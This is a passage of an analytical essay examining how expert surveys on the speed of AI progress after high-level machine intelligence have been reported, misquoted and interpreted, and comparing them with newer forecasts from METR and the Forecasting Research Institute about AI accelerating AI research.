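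The answers barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but someone who read only summaries of them could easily think that researchers had changed their minds. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues reported only the two-year answers and called explosive progress after HLMI "possible but improbable". For the 2022 survey, Grace's announcement and the summary by AI Impacts gave only the thirty-year answers and used the word "probably" for both vastly better AI and a dramatic speedup.

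Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2023 survey reports the two-year and thirty-year medians for all three rounds. It concludes that respondents gave fast takeoff "substantial credence" but did not expect it, so writers can emphasize either point.

### How other writers have cited the question

In June 2017 Scott Alexander discussed the 2016 survey on Slate Star Codex. He wrote that 40% of experts saw a better-than-even chance that AI, once above human level, would "explode" and suddenly become vastly more intelligent than people. He got that figure from the argument question by adding the 12% of respondents who chose "quite likely", the 17% who chose "likely" and half of the 21% who chose "about even chance", which makes 39.5%.

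The argument those respondents rated is about the speed of technological progress and does not mention AI becoming vastly more intelligent than people. The superintelligence question is much closer to that idea, and its answers were far lower. At most a quarter of the 2016 respondents gave more than 25% for the two-year window, so at most a quarter can have thought that outcome more likely than not.

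Alexander then multiplied the 40% by the 50% of experts who saw at least a one-in-ten chance of above-human AI within ten years, and by the 70% who thought a well-known argument about AI risk pointed at an important problem. The result, 14%, was his rough estimate of the share who believed that hostile, superintelligent AI might arrive soon. Using 25% instead of 40% would give at most 9%. Both calculations assume that the three beliefs are unrelated, which Alexander could not check because he did not have individual answers.

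Later in the same post, he reported the superintelligence question's median of 10% and wondered why that question was so much less popular than the one that "used the words 'intelligence explosion'". But the argument respondents read does not contain those words, which come from AI Impacts' heading for it. He was also comparing a median probability (10%) with a share of respondents (40%).

Brian Tomasik, a writer and former software engineer, cites the 2012–13 version of the question on his website, Reducing Suffering. He had placed about two dozen people on a chart running from "hard" (fast) to "soft" (gradual) takeoff, and used the poll to check whether his selection was unusual. He concluded that the polled experts leaned towards a soft takeoff at least as much as the people on his chart.

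Tomasik used the poll's mean of 19% and standard deviation of 24 points to estimate that, if the answers were normally distributed, about 16% of the experts gave a fast takeoff more than a 43% chance. He added that the answers probably weren't normally distributed. In fact, they couldn't have been, because a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would put about a fifth of the answers below zero. His general conclusion still holds, because it also follows from the median of 10%.

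### Changes in the wording

Several of these writers also changed the question when they restated it. In the 2016 survey paper, Grace and colleagues wrote that AI would perform vastly better than humans "in all tasks", but respondents had read "at all professions". They also left out the option that AI would be vastly cheaper. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues kept "all tasks" in the journal version.

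Grace and colleagues make a more serious error in the 2023 preprint, where they describe the question as being about AI that can "outperform humans across all professions", omitting "vastly". Without that word, the question would be almost trivial, because HLMI by definition already outperforms human workers at every task. The same sentence contains the mistaken "20 years". They corrected both errors in the 2025 journal version.

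The phrase "most professions" comes from the 2012–13 poll, though Alexander treated the two versions as "the same question". Tomasik quoted the poll's question accurately but expanded HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence". It stands for "high-level machine intelligence", a term Müller and Bostrom chose to avoid the idea of a general human level.

### What each number can support

A sceptic about fast takeoff can make a good case from the median answer of 10% for the two-year question. The question assumes conditions that favor rapid progress, because machines can already do every task, including AI research, more cheaply than people. Yet the median was 10% in three surveys over seven years. The respondents know from their own work how long experiments take and how often promising ideas fail. If there were a strong technical reason to expect a sudden leap, more machine-learning researchers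 would probably have noticed it.

This shows that most researchers were not convinced, but it doesn't show that they had examined the idea and rejected it. Few had thought about it for long, and their answers varied widely.

Someone worried about a fast takeoff can accept the same 10% and argue that it is too high to ignore. Suppose that being unprepared would cause harm $L$, that preparation would prevent a fraction $f$ of it, and that preparation costs $C$. Preparing is worthwhile if

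$$0.1 \times f \times L > C.$$

If harm $L$ has a 10% probability, preparation that would prevent a fifth of it is worth up to 2% of $L$. Halving the probability to 5% would lower this to 1%, which could still be an enormous sum. The argument therefore works as long as the 10% is roughly right.

However, the 10% applies only if HLMI exists. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2047, which roughly halves the probability of such a takeoff starting by then. The values of $L$ and $f$ also have to come from other sources, because the superintelligence question did not ask whether a fast takeoff would be harmful or whether preparation would help.

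The 60% supports a different claim, that AI would not naturally stop improving at human level. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains why progress might continue after AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers together. In the paper's conservative scenario, developers lack the electricity to make training runs larger, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Better algorithms and more chips still make AI's total research effort grow about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year. These trends don't depend on how capable people are, so there is no obvious reason for them to stop at human level.

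A feedback loop could make progress faster still, but only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. Otherwise each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the loop dies out. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the photocopier, which saved time for the people developing the next photocopier, but far too little to set off explosive progress. They think there is a roughly even chance that AI progress would keep accelerating.

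Their argument is mainly about thinking, and they accept that experiments, equipment and physical labor would slow things down. Physical work matters even more for AI that must be vastly better than humans at all professions. The 60% figure for thirty years is also poor evidence for a *fast* takeoff, because someone certain that the gap between human-level and vastly superhuman AI would last 25 years should answer 0% for two years and 100% for thirty.

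### Where two years falls on Bostrom's scale

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. A two-year takeoff is moderate on this scale.

The two-year answer covers every fast takeoff and the shorter moderate ones, so a respondent's probability of a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense cannot be higher than that answer and may be much lower. The thirty-year answer also covers some slow takeoffs. Müller and Bostrom used the term "fast takeoff" more loosely than Bostrom did in his book when they described the poll's 10% as the probability of one.

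These scenarios would leave people with very different options. Reducing Suffering quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's suggestion of a takeoff lasting "hours or seconds", which would leave no time for anyone to respond, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expects a "semi-hard takeoff" over a few years, with people and institutions involved throughout. The two-year limit puts Tegmark's scenario in the same category as a takeoff lasting 23 months, but excludes one lasting three years.

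Bostrom's end point is different too. He defines superintelligence by *cognitive* performance, so an AI could qualify without being any good at plumbing.

### A takeoff could begin before HLMI

A takeoff could be well under way by the time HLMI exists, although all these arguments treat HLMI as its start. AI research is only one of the tasks that HLMI requires. If machines master it early, the feedback loop can begin years before HLMI, and the survey question covers only the time after HLMI.

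Suppose AI takes over AI research in 2032 and surpasses the best scientists in every field by 2034. Robots can't match plumbers until 2038, so HLMI arrives then. AI becomes vastly better than humans at all professions in 2042. A respondent who foresaw all this should give a 0% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of HLMI, because it takes four. Yet an intelligence explosion would have happened between 2032 and 2034.

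The two-year figure can also overstate the probability of a fast takeoff. AI might improve steadily over thirty years and become vastly better than people at every profession except one. Once it matched people at that last profession, it might need only a few more months to become vastly better at it. The correct two-year answer would then be 100%, even though progress had been gradual. Since the error can go either way, no simple correction turns the 10% into the probability of a fast takeoff.

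How much this matters depends on the order in which machines master different skills. In a 2016 report on forecasts of HLMI, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy considered the possibility that the skills most relevant to AI improving itself would reach human level last. In that case, the survey's two-year period would start at about the right time.

The 2016 respondents seem to have expected something like this. Alexander pointed out on Slate Star Codex that they put the automation of AI research about 80 years away, later than any other job or task on the list, and the automation of all jobs about 40 years after that. He noted that a feedback loop could explain why AI research would be the last job automated, but not why the remaining jobs would take another 40 years.

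Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected AI to master the AI researcher's job earlier than the 2016 group had, but expected truck driving, retail sales and surgery to take longer, which narrowed the gap between the forecasts. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance of AI researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, and of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 24. If both forecasts were right, AI could produce good research papers for five years before the two-year period began. However, writing a paper is only part of a researcher's job, and the two forecasts come from different sets of answers.

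Some forecasts start before human-level AI. In Astral Codex Ten (2023), Alexander summarized one by the researcher Tom Davidson that starts when AI can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value. One reader suspected that "100%" of jobs really meant white-collar ones, and asked whether this AI would find the leak in an attic water tank. Alexander's own estimates, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, start when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

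| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 medians | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | AI is vastly better or cheaper at all professions | 10% chance within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| Davidson, in Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 20% of jobs by value | AI can do all jobs, then becomes significantly superhuman | about 3 years, then up to 1 more |
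| Alexander's "superhuman gap", in Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI is smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% chance within 1 year, 50% within 4, 75% within 10 |
| Alexander's "Bostromian superintelligence gap", in Astral Codex Ten | the same | AI could advance technology by a century in one year | 25% chance within 2 years, 50% within 10, 75% within 50 |

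Davidson's forecast shows how much the starting point matters. The whole process takes about four years, but only the last year would fall after HLMI if "all jobs" includes physical ones. Someone who shared this view should therefore give a high probability on the two-year question.

The last row is the most useful comparison with the survey. Alexander's interval starts before HLMI, which leaves more progress to make, and its end point is arguably harder to reach than AI Impacts'. Both differences should lower his two-year probability, but it is two and a half times the survey median, so he clearly expects a faster takeoff than the typical respondent did. The "superhuman gap" is less informative because AI could reach the end of that gap without doing any physical work.

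### Newer evidence on AI speeding up AI research

In 2025, METR, a group that tests AI models, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study of what might happen once AI can do AI research. They questioned eight people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects.

The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. METR measured progress in "effective compute", which counts both more computing power and better algorithms. If developers use twice as much computing power and their algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times faster if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

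The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When participants also had to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The experts reacted much more strongly to a scenario in which a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, they thought a tripling was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

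The pilot had only 18 participants, so it can't replace a survey of hundreds of researchers, and METR calls the results only suggestive. But it covered AI speeding up its own progress, which the AI Impacts question misses because AI could triple the speed of that progress while robots still can't do a plumber's job.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on a test of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the round closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. One reader cautioned that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five.

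In the spring of 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the round closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasters who underestimate progress in programming may also underestimate how soon AI can help with AI research, but these results do not show how much faster that research would become.

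AI could do a large share of the research without speeding it up much. Suppose that AI takes over a share $s$ of the work and finishes it instantly, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

If AI takes over a quarter of the work, the work goes only about 1.33 times as fast. Tripling the speed would require AI to take over two thirds of the work, and a tenfold increase would require 90%. These are shares of the time people would have needed, so the formula leaves out any useful research they would never have had time to attempt.
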